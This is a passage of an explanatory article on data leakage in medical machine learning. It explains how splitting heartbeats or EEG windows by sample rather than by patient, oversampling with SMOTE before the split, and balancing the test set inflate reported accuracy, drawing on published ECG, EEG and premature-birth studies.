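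Kachuee's network is the clearest case, because the same team tested it both ways and published the results for every class. The two test sets differ in more than their patients. The beat-wise test set has 1,608 class Q beats, nearly all from patients with pacemakers, while DS2 has seven. These beats are easy to recognise, but the beat-wise accuracy is still 93.1% without them.

The two networks also trained on different amounts of data, a difference that is harder to remove. The beat-wise network trained on 87,756 beats from all 47 people, while the patient-wise network trained on 51,021 beats from 22 recordings. Training the patient-wise network on more people might close some of the 12-point gap, but this comparison can't show how much.

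The other network in Cao's study fell further, from 82.7% to 62.1%, but this is much weaker evidence of leakage because the drop mostly reflects a change from one kind of failure to another. Under the beat-wise split, the network labelled nearly every beat as normal, found 0.4% of the V beats and no S or F beats, and scored just under the test set's 82.8% baseline, so it had no inflated skill to lose. When trained on DS1, the rebuilt network instead labelled roughly 20,000 beats as V, and about one in eight of those labels was correct.

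### Why S and F beats suffer most

Li and colleagues' 2D network found 90.0% of S beats with a random split but 9.7% with the DS1/DS2 split. Its recall for F beats fell from 87.5% to 0.5%. They use these figures to warn about random splits, and the pattern closely matches Cao's results.

An S beat usually travels through the ventricles by the normal route, so its QRS complex looks much like the patient's ordinary one. It differs mainly in arriving early and in the shape or position of its P wave. Whether a beat is early depends on the patient's usual rhythm, and P waves are small and vary between people, so a network has little information for identifying an S beat from a single beat of a new patient. If it has trained on hundreds of S beats from the same patient, it can learn the small differences that mark them in that recording.

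An F beat is a blend of a normal and a ventricular beat, so its shape depends on how each looks in that patient and how much of each is in the blend. Even a cardiologist needs the neighbouring beats to recognise it. V beats, by contrast, have a wide, odd QRS complex in nearly everyone, so classifiers recognise them more reliably in new patients. In Cao's comparison, the recall of Kachuee's network for V beats rose from 82.3% to 92.4% with the change of patients, but its precision fell from 96.6% to 30.9% because it labelled far too many beats as V.

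The small number of patients makes this worse. A beat-wise split puts about four-fifths of the fusion beats from records 208 and 213 in training, so a recall of 94% for F shows little more than that the network can recognise other fusion beats from the same two people. It also puts about 1,100 of the S beats from record 232 in training, while DS1 contains none of them.

More advanced models still struggle with these classes. Li and colleagues' own system is built around a language model that reads ten seconds of ECG at a time, as both a signal and a picture, and can call separate programs to measure the timing and shape of each beat. On DS2 it correctly identified 32% of the S beats and labelled 64% as normal. It also labelled 91% of the F beats as normal. Without the program that supplies the timing and shape measurements, the macro-F1 fell from 0.593 to 0.353, so the network did not extract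 that information well from the trace by itself.

Their system had an F1 score of 0.39 for S beats, compared with about 0.51 for de Chazal's 2004 classifier. This comparison is limited because the results depend heavily on one woman's beats, but two decades of larger models have not solved the problem.

Overall accuracy hides most of this because S and F beats are rare. Together they make up 4.5% of DS2, so a classifier can miss every one of them and still score 95.5%. The collapse in S and F recall accounts for less than 4 of the 12 points of accuracy that Kachuee's network lost, and most of the rest came from mislabelled normal beats. The loss is clearer in the network's average recall over the four classes N, S, V and F, which fell from 88% to 45%.

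Li and colleagues compare models on both micro-F1, which for this task is the same as accuracy, and macro-F1. One network scored 0.907 on micro-F1 but 0.363 on macro-F1, and their own system scored 0.950 and 0.593. Both would seem close to solving the problem if judged by micro-F1 alone.

### Scores above 99%

Several studies report accuracies above 99% on this database, but such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the beats were split. Benmessaoud, Medjani and colleagues (2024) reached 99.24% in *High quality ECG dataset based on MIT-BIH recordings for improved heartbeats classification*. They used 80% of 109,494 beats for training and 20% for testing, and they neither mention keeping patients apart nor claim a patient-wise test. Their network detected 92.9% of S beats and 89.9% of F beats, which is typical of a beat-wise split and far above what other networks reach on DS2.

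They attribute their gain over earlier work to better data. They changed Kachuee and colleagues' method of cutting out beats so that a piece no longer mixes the waves of two successive beats. This may well be an improvement. It also removes the overlap between adjacent pieces, and since the score stayed so high, overlap can't be the main source of inflated results. But their comparison of datasets can't show that the new pieces carry more information about disease, because pieces that preserve more detail about the patient would also raise the score in a beat-wise test.

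Cao and colleagues report that Romdhane and Atri described their network's test as patient-wise when it was beat-wise. Readers can detect this kind of mislabelling only from the details of the procedure.

The 2018 study by Mousavi, Afghah and Acharya is harder to judge. They report an accuracy of 99.92% with a beat-wise split and 99.53% with a patient-wise one, where their network found 88.9% of S beats with a precision of 92.6%. Nothing in their description suggests that the patient-wise result came from a hidden beat-wise split. They list the recordings of DS1 and DS2, and they state that they oversampled the rare classes only after the split and only in the training data. They left F beats out of the patient-wise test, which made it a little easier. If those 388 beats were put back and all counted as errors, the accuracy would still be about 98.8%.

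The result remains an outlier. The other classifiers in their patient-wise comparison reached 93.0% at most, and Li's much larger system made about ten times as many errors eight years later. Their code is public, so someone could settle the matter by running it. The network labels beats in sequences, and in training it receives the correct label of the previous beat as an input. They write that it doesn't get these labels in testing, and the score is valid only if that is true. The way the program groups test beats into sequences also matters, because a sequence of beats from a single class would reveal their label. Until someone has checked, the score is unexplained.

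Readers can usually identify the split from a few details even when a paper doesn't name it. DS2 has about 49,700 beats, while a random fifth of the database has about 21,900. A test set with well over a thousand Q beats must include beats from the patients with pacemakers, whom DS1 and DS2 leave out. S and F recall near 90% on this database is also a reason to recheck how the paper split the data.

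### Brain scans, tissue, eyes and blood pressure

The same error has larger and smaller effects elsewhere in medicine. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) summarise two of the larger ones in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*. Yağış and colleagues divided two-dimensional slices of brain scans at random and found that this inflated accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease by 29% to 55% across four datasets. Bussola and colleagues studied microscope images of tissue, which researchers cut into small tiles, and found that having tiles from one person in both training and validation data inflated scores by up to 41%.

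Ullah and colleagues' own measurement is much smaller. They used photographs of the back of the eye from about 3,300 patients, one photograph per eye. A random split by photograph can put a patient's left eye in training and the right eye in the test set. They trained models on splits by photograph and by patient, then compared them on the same test eyes, some of which had a partner in the training data and some of which did not. Having the partner eye in the training data raised the average AUC across the diseases by 1.2 points.

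A patient's two eyes share a camera, a light source and much of their biology, which could have produced a larger effect, but they are different objects and often have different labels. On average, 44% of the patients with a given disease had it in only one eye. Successive slices of one brain, by contrast, are nearly identical and always have the same diagnosis. The inflation from having a patient on both sides of the split seems to depend on how alike the samples are and how often they share a label, and heartbeats are closer to brain slices than to eyes in both respects.

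*Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* (Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) compared patient-wise and recording-wise splits on a far larger group than the MIT-BIH database. The data were 124,427 thirty-second ECG recordings from 7,412 people who measured themselves at home. Decision-tree models estimated blood pressure from 280 features, 278 of which came from the ECG. The correlation between estimated and measured pressure was between 0.29 and 0.38 with the patient-wise split, and between 0.56 and 0.65 with the recording-wise split, which let different recordings of one person fall on both sides.

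The patient-wise models were hardly better than always guessing the median of the training data. For systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) in men, their average error was 11.8 mmHg, compared with 12.3 for the median. The recording-wise error was 9.9. If an ECG contains so little information about a new patient's blood pressure, most of the improvement must come from identifying patients and predicting their usual pressure. This is also good evidence that thirty seconds of a single lead contain much of the information needed to identify a person, even among thousands.

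Part of the difference between the patient-wise and recording-wise results comes from a change in the mix of people. The patient-wise test included at most six recordings per person, while the recording-wise test included all of them, including more than 3,600 from one person. Heavy users like this are the easiest to recognise and account for the most recordings in the recording-wise test. On the other hand, more than a quarter of the participants had only one recording, so none of their data could leak.

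### The case for testing on the same patients

In 2017, Sohrab Saeb and colleagues argued in the journal *GigaScience* that a test should imitate the way people will use the classifier, so a tool for diagnosing new patients needs a patient-wise test. Using data from wearable sensors, they showed that recording-wise cross-validation can make such a tool look far more accurate than it is. Max Little and colleagues replied in the same journal that a patient-wise split is not automatically right either. Saeb's group also contributed to that reply.

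A patient-wise score can be too pessimistic when a dataset has few patients and they differ a lot, because leaving some out removes whole kinds of patient from the training data. The model then does badly on those patients for lack of examples, and its error is higher than that of the final model, which would train on everyone. The MIT-BIH database is an obvious candidate for this problem. Nearly all its training examples of fusion beats (class F) came from one woman, and a recall of 0.5% on that class in DS2 reflects this as much as any weakness in the network.

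But a beat-wise split tests the model on patients it was trained on, so it does not correct this pessimism, and its 87.5% is no better as an estimate for new patients. To train on more patients, a researcher can leave out one patient at a time, so that each model trains on 42 of the 43 people without pacemakers. Even that helps little for fusion beats, because nearly all of them come from two people, and a model tested on one can learn them almost only from the other. This database therefore can't show how well a classifier recognises fusion beats in new patients.

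Little's argument is stronger when a device will be adapted to its user. De Chazal and Reilly (2006), in *A patient adapting heartbeat classifier using ECG morphology and heart-beat interval features*, described such a system two years after the DS1 and DS2 study. A general classifier first labels the whole recording. An expert then checks a fraction of the beats and corrects the labels where necessary, and the system adapts to that patient. This is realistic in a hospital that analyses day-long recordings, since a technician looks at them anyway.

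Having the same person in the training and test data also makes sense for wearable monitors that are adapted to their wearers. Ye, Pallauf and colleagues (2011) trained on the MIT-BIH database plus a small amount of data from the people who would wear the sensors, then tested on long-term recordings. They report that adding this data could improve classification significantly. A test on different people would not measure how well the device works for the person it was adapted to.

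A random 80/20 split is still the wrong test for these devices. It lets them learn from later beats, and it gives the classifier about 24 minutes of cardiologist-labelled beats from each half-hour recording. A user might label five minutes at the start, which may not contain a single S beat. A fair test would train the general classifier on other people, adapt it with the first few minutes of the new person's recording, and score it only on what comes later. The score should be reported with the number of labelled beats, because a device that needs an expert to label 300 beats for every user is a different product from one that needs ten.

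The later data should preferably come from another day. Beat shape changes with the position of the electrodes, and a wearer who takes the sensor off at night will not put it back in exactly the same place. A test within one half-hour recording, where nobody moved the electrodes, can't show whether the calibration still works after they move. The MIT-BIH database has almost no data for testing this, since only one man has two recordings in it.

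A calibrated device also needs a stricter baseline than "always normal". In the blood pressure study, a model could do fairly well by recognising a person and returning that person's usual pressure, but calibration already provides that number. The device is useful only if it tracks changes from hour to hour. The right comparison is therefore with a program that always predicts the wearer's average pressure or, for heartbeats, the wearer's most common label.

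## Heart attack detection, where recognising the patient gives the answer

A program that only recognises the patient is right about 90.5% of the time on the MIT-BIH heartbeats. On the PTB database, the same program would be right every time, because the diagnosis of a heart attack (myocardial infarction, the death of heart muscle after an artery blocks) applies to the patient, so all of that patient's beats have the same label.

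Martin, Izquierdo and colleagues (2021), in *Near real-time single-beat myocardial infarction detection from single-lead electrocardiogram*, cut 60,855 beats from the recordings of the 148 heart attack patients and 52 controls, or about 300 per person. Splitting the beats randomly into ten folds puts about 270 of each person's beats in the training data, so a network can score 100% by learning which of the 200 people a beat comes from and whether that person was ill.

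Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, tested whether recognising people was enough to classify depression. They trained a model only to recognise 63 people from short pieces of EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and then replaced each predicted identity with that person's diagnosis. This gave a perfect AUC of 1.000 for depression.

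### Giving patients random diagnoses

Researchers can test whether a network recognises patients by giving each patient one of two labels at random, in place of the diagnosis, and copying it to all of that patient's beats. They then split the beats at random and train and score the network as usual. The labels are unrelated to disease, so a network that relied on signs of disease would be right about half the time. A much higher score must come from recognising patients. With a patient-wise split, the network is tested on patients it has not seen, so its score should fall to chance.

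Martin and colleagues ran this test on the PTB database, but only with a beat-wise split. They gave the 200 people random labels and trained the network for 90 passes through the data. They show training curves but give no final figure, and conclude that the network can memorise patients if it trains for long enough.

Carlson, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2025), in *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist*, measured both halves on brain recordings from 26 mice, cut into 58,135 one-second pieces. Their network had a single hidden layer of ten units. The table gives its AUC for three labels.

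| Label | Random split of pieces | Split by mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Stressful or calm situation (varies within each mouse) | 0.932 | 0.886 |
| Normal mouse or mutant (fixed for each mouse) | 0.980 | 0.639 |
| Random label (fixed for each mouse) | 0.979 | 0.579 |

With a random split, the network predicted meaningless labels as well as it predicted the real mutation. The score of 0.579 is consistent with chance, since the standard deviation across the five folds was 0.129. The score for stress fell much less because every mouse had both stressful and calm recordings, so recognising the mouse did not reveal whether a recording was stressful. Heart attack labels are like the mutation, because recognising the patient gives the answer, while heartbeat types are closer to stress.

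Carlson and colleagues also randomly assigned one of five labels to each of 16 people who had three EEG sessions apiece. Accuracy was 100% when they split the pieces of the recordings at random, but 20.9% when they split by person, close to the 20% expected from guessing. It was still 93.7% when they held out whole sessions but let the same people appear in training. Splitting by recording therefore offers little protection against leakage when people are this easy to recognise.

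Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, turned the idea into a statistical test. They shuffle the diagnoses among the participants 1,000 times, retrain the classifier each time, and compare the score from the real diagnoses with the 1,000 scores from shuffled ones. On voice recordings from 22 men, half of them with Parkinson's disease, classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses had an AUC of about 0.95. The classifier trained on the real diagnoses scored no better, so it had learned little or nothing about the disease. In a finger-tapping task, the classifier trained on the real diagnoses scored higher than nearly all of those trained on shuffled diagnoses, so it had learned something about Parkinson's as well as recognising people.

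The shuffled scores fell as the number of participants increased. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of telling more people apart, but the larger groups also included people with far fewer recordings, which would lower the scores too.

A high score with random labels shows that a network can succeed by recognising patients, but not that it did so when trained on real labels, or that it would fail on new patients. In the depression study by Ugail and colleagues, recognition alone gave a perfect score, yet the AUC of the classifier trained on real labels fell only from 0.9996 to 0.939 when they split the data by person. This form of the test also needs one fixed label per person, so it doesn't apply directly to heartbeat types.

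### One network under three splits

Martin and colleagues also compared beat-wise, recording-wise and patient-wise splits on the PTB database. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the trace one moment at a time and carries information forward from earlier moments. Its input was one second of lead II around each R peak. They tracked its score over 80 passes through the training data.

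With a patient-wise split, test accuracy levelled off after 20 to 25 passes through the training data, while training accuracy kept climbing into the high nineties. With a beat-wise split, test accuracy climbed along with training accuracy and showed no sign of overfitting. With a recording-wise split, the score on new recordings of known patients started to worsen later than the score on new patients. Martin and colleagues suggest that the network first learns something about the disease and only later learns to recognise patients.

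Their patient-wise accuracy was 91.4% when they chose the stopping point for the best accuracy. Always answering "heart attack" would score 83.4%, eight points lower, but the network wrongly labelled 31% of healthy beats. When they chose the stopping point to balance the two kinds of error, accuracy was 89.6% and the network wrongly labelled 19% of healthy beats. They mention no separate validation patients. If they picked the stopping points on the test folds, both results are somewhat too high.

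### Detecting a heart attack and locating it

The coronary arteries supply different walls of the heart, so doctors also want to know which wall a heart attack has damaged. Fu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Network with Attention Mechanism for Detection and Location of Myocardial Infarction*, tested one network on both tasks with five-fold cross-validation. For detection, it was 99.93% accurate with a beat-wise split and 96.50% with a patient-wise one. For location, where it had to choose between "healthy" and five sites of damage, its accuracy fell from 99.11% to 62.94%.

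The five beat-wise folds for location all scored between 98.1% and 99.9%. The patient-wise folds scored 62%, 59%, 46%, 73% and 75%. The patient-wise average of 63% is still far better than the 22% from always giving the most common answer, so the network had learned something about location that carried over to new patients.

The spread is wide mainly because there are few patients. The table combines Fu's results with the patient counts for each class from *Detecting and interpreting myocardial infarction using fully convolutional neural networks* (Strodthoff and Strodthoff, 2018).

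| Class | Patients | Expected in one test fold | Recall in the worst patient-wise fold | Recall in the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 52 | 10 | 67% | 97% |
| Inferior (lower wall) | 30 | 6 | 42% | 93% |
| Antero-septal (front wall and the wall between the ventricles) | 27 | 5 | 13% | 69% |
| Infero-lateral (lower and side walls) | 23 | 5 | 2% | 95% |
| Anterior (front wall) | 17 | 3 | 40% | 90% |
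| Antero-lateral (front and side walls) | 16 | 3 | 23% | 100% |

If a test fold has three antero-lateral patients, each accounts for about 33 points of that class's recall. The six classes have 165 patients, or 33 per fold. If a network classified 63% of patients correctly, and got either all or none of each patient's beats right, the random choice of test patients would give the fold scores a standard deviation of about 8 points. The actual standard deviation is about 12 points, so the choice of patients could explain most of the spread. The same calculation gives the average score a margin of error of about ±7 points.

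The training groups were also small. Fu and colleagues trained on three-fifths of the patients, about ten of whom had antero-lateral damage. The classes overlap too, since damage to the front wall can extend into the side wall. Strodthoff and Strodthoff thought the database was too small to separate all these sites, so they merged them into two groups of 62 and 65 patients.

### Why some drops are small

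The next table compares the accuracy of Fu's network with that of three others. The figures for Han and Shi's network come from Fu and colleagues. Those for the multi-branch network that W. Liu, Q. Huang and colleagues published in 2018 come from *Deep Learning for Detecting and Locating Myocardial Infarction by Electrocardiogram* (Xiong, Lee and Chan, 2022), a review of 59 studies, 47 of which used the PTB database. The last row is from *Deep Learning for Cardiologist-level Myocardial Infarction Detection in Electrocardiograms* (Gupta, Huerta and colleagues, 2019). Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column is in percentage points.

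| Network | Task | Same patients in training and test | Reported as patient-wise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Detection | 99.93 | 96.50 | 3.4 |
| Fu and colleagues | Location | 99.11 | 62.94 | 36.2 |
| Han and Shi | Detection | 99.92 | 95.49 | 4.4 |
| Han and Shi | Location | 99.72 | 55.74 | 44.0 |
| Multi-branch network | Detection | 99.95 | 98.79 | 1.2 |
| Multi-branch network | Location | 99.81 | 94.82 | 5.0 |
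| Gupta and colleagues | Detection | 99.43 (recording-wise) | 97.83 | 1.6 |

Every score in the third column is above 99%, whether the task is easy or hard, because recognising the patient solves both. The size of the drop therefore depends almost entirely on how well the network does on new patients, and a small drop doesn't mean that the beat-wise test was sound. The drop is small for detection because networks detect heart attacks fairly well in new PTB patients, and large for location because they often fail to locate them.

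The multi-branch network lost only five points on location, but according to Martin and colleagues, its "inter-patient" test put the first 32 beats of every test patient into the training data. Such calibration can make sense for classifying heartbeat types, but not for detecting a heart attack, because correctly labelling those beats "inferior heart attack" already requires the diagnosis. The network's 94.82% is therefore not comparable with Fu's 62.94%.

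The small drop that Gupta and colleagues report, from 99.43% with a recording-wise split to 97.83% with a patient-wise split, is also misleading. Their network, adapted from an earthquake detector, reads ten seconds of raw ECG. The 99.43% is the average of the best 20 of 100 training runs with two leads, V6 and Vz (one of the PTB database's three extra leads). All 100 runs averaged 94.67%, which is lower than the patient-wise result of 96.47% with the same two leads. The 97.83% comes from ten trials with lead II added. These figures can't show how much a recording-wise split inflates the score.

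Gupta and colleagues left out their worst runs, arguing that some random splits produced mismatched training and test data, so the poor scores were not a good measure of the network. But new patients may not match the training data either, and dropping runs because of their test scores is selection on the test set. The patient-wise scores also vary suspiciously little, with a standard deviation of 0.56 points over the ten trials. The test set is a tenth of the 200 patients, or 20 people, so one misclassified person should change the score by about five points. Each trial may be an average over several splits, or the researchers may have selected these splits too.

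They then rank their 99.43% above 14 earlier results and write that those studies do not specify their split. At least one does, since Strodthoff and Strodthoff state in their abstract that they sampled by patient. Their result is probably a better guide to detection on this database. They used only the first recording of each heart attack patient, averaged five networks, and did not use test data to tune or select models. They detected 93.3% of the heart attacks and correctly identified 89.7% of the healthy recordings.

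Patient-wise results have since improved. *A Multi-Domain Feature Fusion CNN for Myocardial Infarction Detection and Localization* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.86% accuracy for location, and 78.21% when the model was trained on the PTB database and tested on the much larger PTB-XL collection. Its patient-wise detection accuracy of 99.98% is harder to explain. Fu and colleagues list other patient-wise results of about 93% to 95%, and misclassifying even one of the roughly 180 patients would normally lower accuracy by about half a percentage point. Someone should reproduce the 99.98% result before others use it as a benchmark.

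### Healthy volunteers make detection easier

A patient-wise split prevents a network from recognising individual patients, but it does not remove other differences between heart attack patients and controls. In the PTB data that Strodthoff and Strodthoff selected, the median age was 61 for the heart attack patients and 38 for the controls. ECGs change with age, so a network can gain accuracy by estimating age. This would also work on new PTB patients, so the patient-wise score would include that gain.

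Age alone could separate many of the patients from the controls. If the ages in each group follow a bell curve with the medians and spreads that Strodthoff and Strodthoff report, a rule that everyone over 50 has had a heart attack would correctly classify about 82% of the patients and 74% of the controls. Their network did much better, so age can't be the whole explanation, but these scores don't show how much it contributed. Sex is less of a concern, since about three-quarters of both groups were men. Any difference in recording equipment between the groups would also help a network tell them apart.

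Martin and colleagues also tested their trained network on PTB patients with other heart diseases, whom they had left out of training. It labelled most beats "heart attack" in 15 of the 17 recordings from patients admitted with cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and in all six recordings from patients admitted with valve disease. They suggest that the network may be detecting dangerous heart conditions in general. It may also be detecting anyone who differs from a group of mostly younger, healthy volunteers. Either way, the patient-wise accuracy of about 90% applies to telling heart attack patients from healthy people. Emergency doctors need to tell heart attacks from other causes of chest pain, and many of their patients are older and have other heart disease.

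## Augmentation before the split

Many researchers enlarge the rare heartbeat classes before they divide the data into training and test sets, so versions of the same heartbeat can end up in both sets. This inflates scores even when each patient supplies only one original example, whereas patient overlap, which inflated the heart attack scores, requires at least two examples from the same person.

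*Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) describes an earlier classification of leakage in which this error is called "late split". The term covers anything researchers fit to or generate from the whole dataset before dividing it, including augmentation and the choice of input features. The table shows the wrong and right orders of steps for a heartbeat classifier.

| Step | Wrong order | Right order |
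|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut all recordings into beats | Assign each patient to training, validation or test |
| 2 | Add altered copies until the classes are equal | Cut the recordings into beats |
| 3 | Shuffle everything and set 20% aside for testing | Add altered copies to the training beats only |
| 4 | Train on the other 80% | Train, and make choices using unaltered validation beats |
| 5 | Test on a mixture of real and altered beats | Test on real beats in their natural proportions |

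In cross-validation, the researcher has to augment the training beats separately for each fold, because a training beat in one fold is a test beat in another. A file augmented in advance would include beats derived from the test beats of every fold.

### The chance that a test beat has a copy in training

Suppose a researcher makes k versions of each beat, including the original, and randomly assigns a share p of all the versions to the test set. For any version in the test set, each of the k − 1 other versions of the same beat also has a probability p of being there, so the chance that none of them is in training is p^(k−1). With p = 20%, that chance is 20% for k = 2, 4% for k = 3 and about 1 in 2 million for k = 10.

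Balancing the classes of the MIT-BIH database takes more than ten versions of every rare beat. Increasing the 803 F beats to match the 90,631 N beats takes about 113 versions of each F beat. The table gives the same calculation for every class, with a random 20% test set.

| Class | Real beats | Versions of each beat | Average number of siblings in training, per test beat | Share of test beats that are real |
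|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 90,631 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Q | 8,043 | 11 | 8 | 9% |
| V | 7,236 | 13 | 9 | 8% |
| S | 2,781 | 33 | 25 | 3% |
| F | 803 | 113 | 90 | 1% |

The test set would contain about 18,100 beats labeled as fusion, of which only about 160 would be real. Across all classes, 76% of the enlarged database would be artificial.

The simplest form of oversampling repeats rare beats unchanged. If this is done before the split, a program could score almost 100% without learning anything about the heart. It would store the training beats and give each test beat the label of its exact match, or "normal" if it found none. Nearly every rare test beat would have a duplicate in training, and nearly all the beats without one would be normal. On a new patient, the program would find no matches and label every beat "normal".

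### Noisy copies and overlapping windows

Adding noise to a beat or rescaling it can leave it almost unchanged. In *A Novel Data Augmentation Strategy for Robust Deep Learning Classification*, Guhdar, Mstafa and Mohammed (2025) standardise each trace to a standard deviation of one. They make one altered copy by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which leaves a correlation of about 0.9999 with the original. They make another by multiplying the trace by 1.2. Many programs rescale every beat to run from zero to one, which would make this second copy an exact duplicate of the original.

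When beats are augmented before the split, the better a network learns to ignore the added distortions, the more easily it matches a test beat to a version of the same beat in the training set.

Overlapping windows have a similar effect. If a researcher cuts a recording into windows that overlap by 75%, every moment away from the ends lies in four windows. When 20% of the windows go to the test set at random, the chance that the other three windows that contain a given test voltage are also in the test set is 0.2³, or 0.8%. More than 99% of the test voltages are therefore also in the training data.

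Lee, Cheon and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on EEG recordings in *Risk of data leakage in estimating the diagnostic performance*. They used one minute of EEG from each of 135 people, 77 with post-traumatic stress disorder and 58 healthy. They cut each minute into shorter windows, with or without 75% overlap, and trained two convolutional networks, EEGNet and CNN-13. In ten-fold cross-validation, they either kept each person's windows in the same fold or assigned all the windows to folds at random. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for patients and for healthy people) as a percentage, with 50% expected from guessing.

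| Network and window length | Person-wise, no overlap | Person-wise, 75% overlap | Random, no overlap | Random, 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, 60 seconds | 74.8 | 75.8 | 74.3 | 76.4 |
| EEGNet, 10 seconds | 79.9 | 78.1 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| CNN-13, 60 seconds | 62.1 | 65.4 | 65.1 | 61.3 |
| CNN-13, 10 seconds | 68.0 | 80.3 | 74.2 | 83.6 |

The 60-second rows are a control because each person has only one window, so all four procedures are the same and their scores differ only by chance. With ten-second windows and random splitting, EEGNet's accuracy rose to 97.8% even without overlap, so most of the inflation came from having the same person on both sides of the split. Adding overlap cut the error rate from 2.2% to 0.1%.

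CNN-13 gained much less from the leak, about six points without overlapping windows and three with them. The same procedure can therefore inflate one network's score by 20 points and another's by three, which distorts comparisons between networks. With person-wise splitting, overlapping windows raised CNN-13's score by 12 points, a legitimate benefit of more training data.

Lee and colleagues scored the person-wise and random columns differently. In the person-wise column, they counted a person as correctly classified only if the network was right about more than 60% of that person's windows, while in the random column they scored each window separately. This difference in scoring could explain a gap of a few points, but not a score of 99.9%.

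### SMOTE: blends of two real examples

SMOTE creates artificial examples of a rare class by interpolation. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a survey of the method, give its rule:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i)

Here x_i is a real example of the rare class, x_j is one of its five nearest neighbours in that class, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. For heartbeats, x_i and x_j are lists of voltages over time, and λ is the same at every moment. If the two beats have voltages of 0.40 and 0.60 at some moment and λ is 0.25, the new beat has a voltage of 0.45 there.

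Each artificial beat therefore contains information about the two real beats it was made from, its parents. If a random 20% of the data go to the test set, an artificial beat has a 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, chance of having both parents in training. The other 36% of the artificial beats in training have at least one parent in the test set. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, measured a share of 36.6% on a sample dataset about 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company. Of the artificial beats in the test set, 96% have at least one parent in training.

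Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed that oversampling before the split is enough to produce a high score from pure noise. They generated 10,000 random points with five coordinates each and labelled 10% of them positive at random. A classifier trained on these data had an AUC of 0.49, about what chance would give. The AUC was 0.48 when they applied SMOTE after the split and 0.95 when they applied it before.

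The 0.95 arises because SMOTE places new positive points on the lines between neighbouring positive points. After a random split, many positive test points lie on or near lines that also hold positive training points. The classifier learns where those lines are, even though the original labels mean nothing.

### Eleven studies of premature birth

The same team then looked for this error in published work. They chose a public database of electrical recordings from the uterus, made through electrodes on the abdomen, which researchers use to predict premature birth. It holds one recording from each of 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. A random split of the original data therefore keeps patients apart, so any leakage must come from a later step.

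Vandewiele and colleagues found 24 machine-learning studies of this database and suspected that 11 of them had oversampled before splitting. They rebuilt all 11, using more than fifty kinds of input feature. Where a paper left out a detail, they chose the most favourable option. When they oversampled before the split, all 11 results came within five percentage points of the published ones. The table gives the AUC, multiplied by 100, for the six studies that reported it for the whole database. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that makes more artificial examples where the rare class is harder to separate.

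| Classifier and oversampling method | Published | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 92.0 | 96.6 | 60.8 | 49.5 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 98.6 | 96.1 | 57.4 | 46.4 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 94.0 | 96.4 | 47.0 | 43.8 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 99.0 | 99.1 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
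| Neural network, SMOTE | 94.0 | 95.6 | 50.7 | 49.1 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, ADASYN | 99.4 | 99.3 | 62.4 | 57.5 |

Oversampling after the split instead of before it lowered the AUC by 36 to 49 points, leaving most of the classifiers little better than guessing. Even after the team tried 19 oversampling methods and tuned their settings, the best AUC for any of the 11 studies was 65.3. Correct oversampling helped by 1.6 to 11.2 points across the 11 studies, far too little to lift a classifier from guessing to near perfection.

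The evidence that the original researchers used the wrong order is indirect, since it rests on the match between the rebuilt scores and the published ones. But the match holds for 11 studies with several kinds of classifier, and the correct order produced scores far from the published ones. One of the paper's reviewers called the error quite obvious, though the 11 studies had passed review, some at prominent journals.

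The error is also common outside this field. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample that 37% of published applications using SMOTE resample the whole dataset before splitting it.

### Artificially balanced test sets

Augmenting before the split also changes the mix of classes in the test set, which then contains as many abnormal beats as normal ones. This makes the classifier's alarms look much more reliable than they would be in practice.

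If a classifier finds a share r of the true cases and raises false alarms on a share f of the other beats, and there are n other beats for every true case, then:

precision = r / (r + n × f)

DS2 has about 24 normal-type beats for every S beat. The table compares the results of a classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate on a balanced test set and at this natural ratio.

| Measure | One S beat per normal beat | One S beat per 24 normal beats |
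|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 94% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy of always answering "normal" | 50% | 96% |

The same classifier beats the "always normal" program by 37.5 points of accuracy on the balanced set but does slightly worse than that program at the natural ratio. There are 113 normal-type beats for each F beat, so the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of only about 12% for F beats.

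Recall and AUC do not depend on the ratio between the classes, so class balance can't explain the AUC results on premature birth or random points.

For measures that depend on the ratio, it is harder to separate the effect of balance from the effect of copying. Roy used the customer data to predict which customers would leave, and tested SMOTE and class weighting in both orders. Class weighting makes errors on the rare class count for more during training, but adds no examples. The table gives averages over ten kinds of classifier and 15 random splits.

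| Remedy for imbalance | Order | Accuracy | F1 for customers who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | Before the split | 84.0% | 0.839 |
| SMOTE | After the split | 76.8% | 0.579 |
| Class weighting | Before the split | 76.7% | 0.572 |
| Class weighting | After the split | 76.6% | 0.570 |

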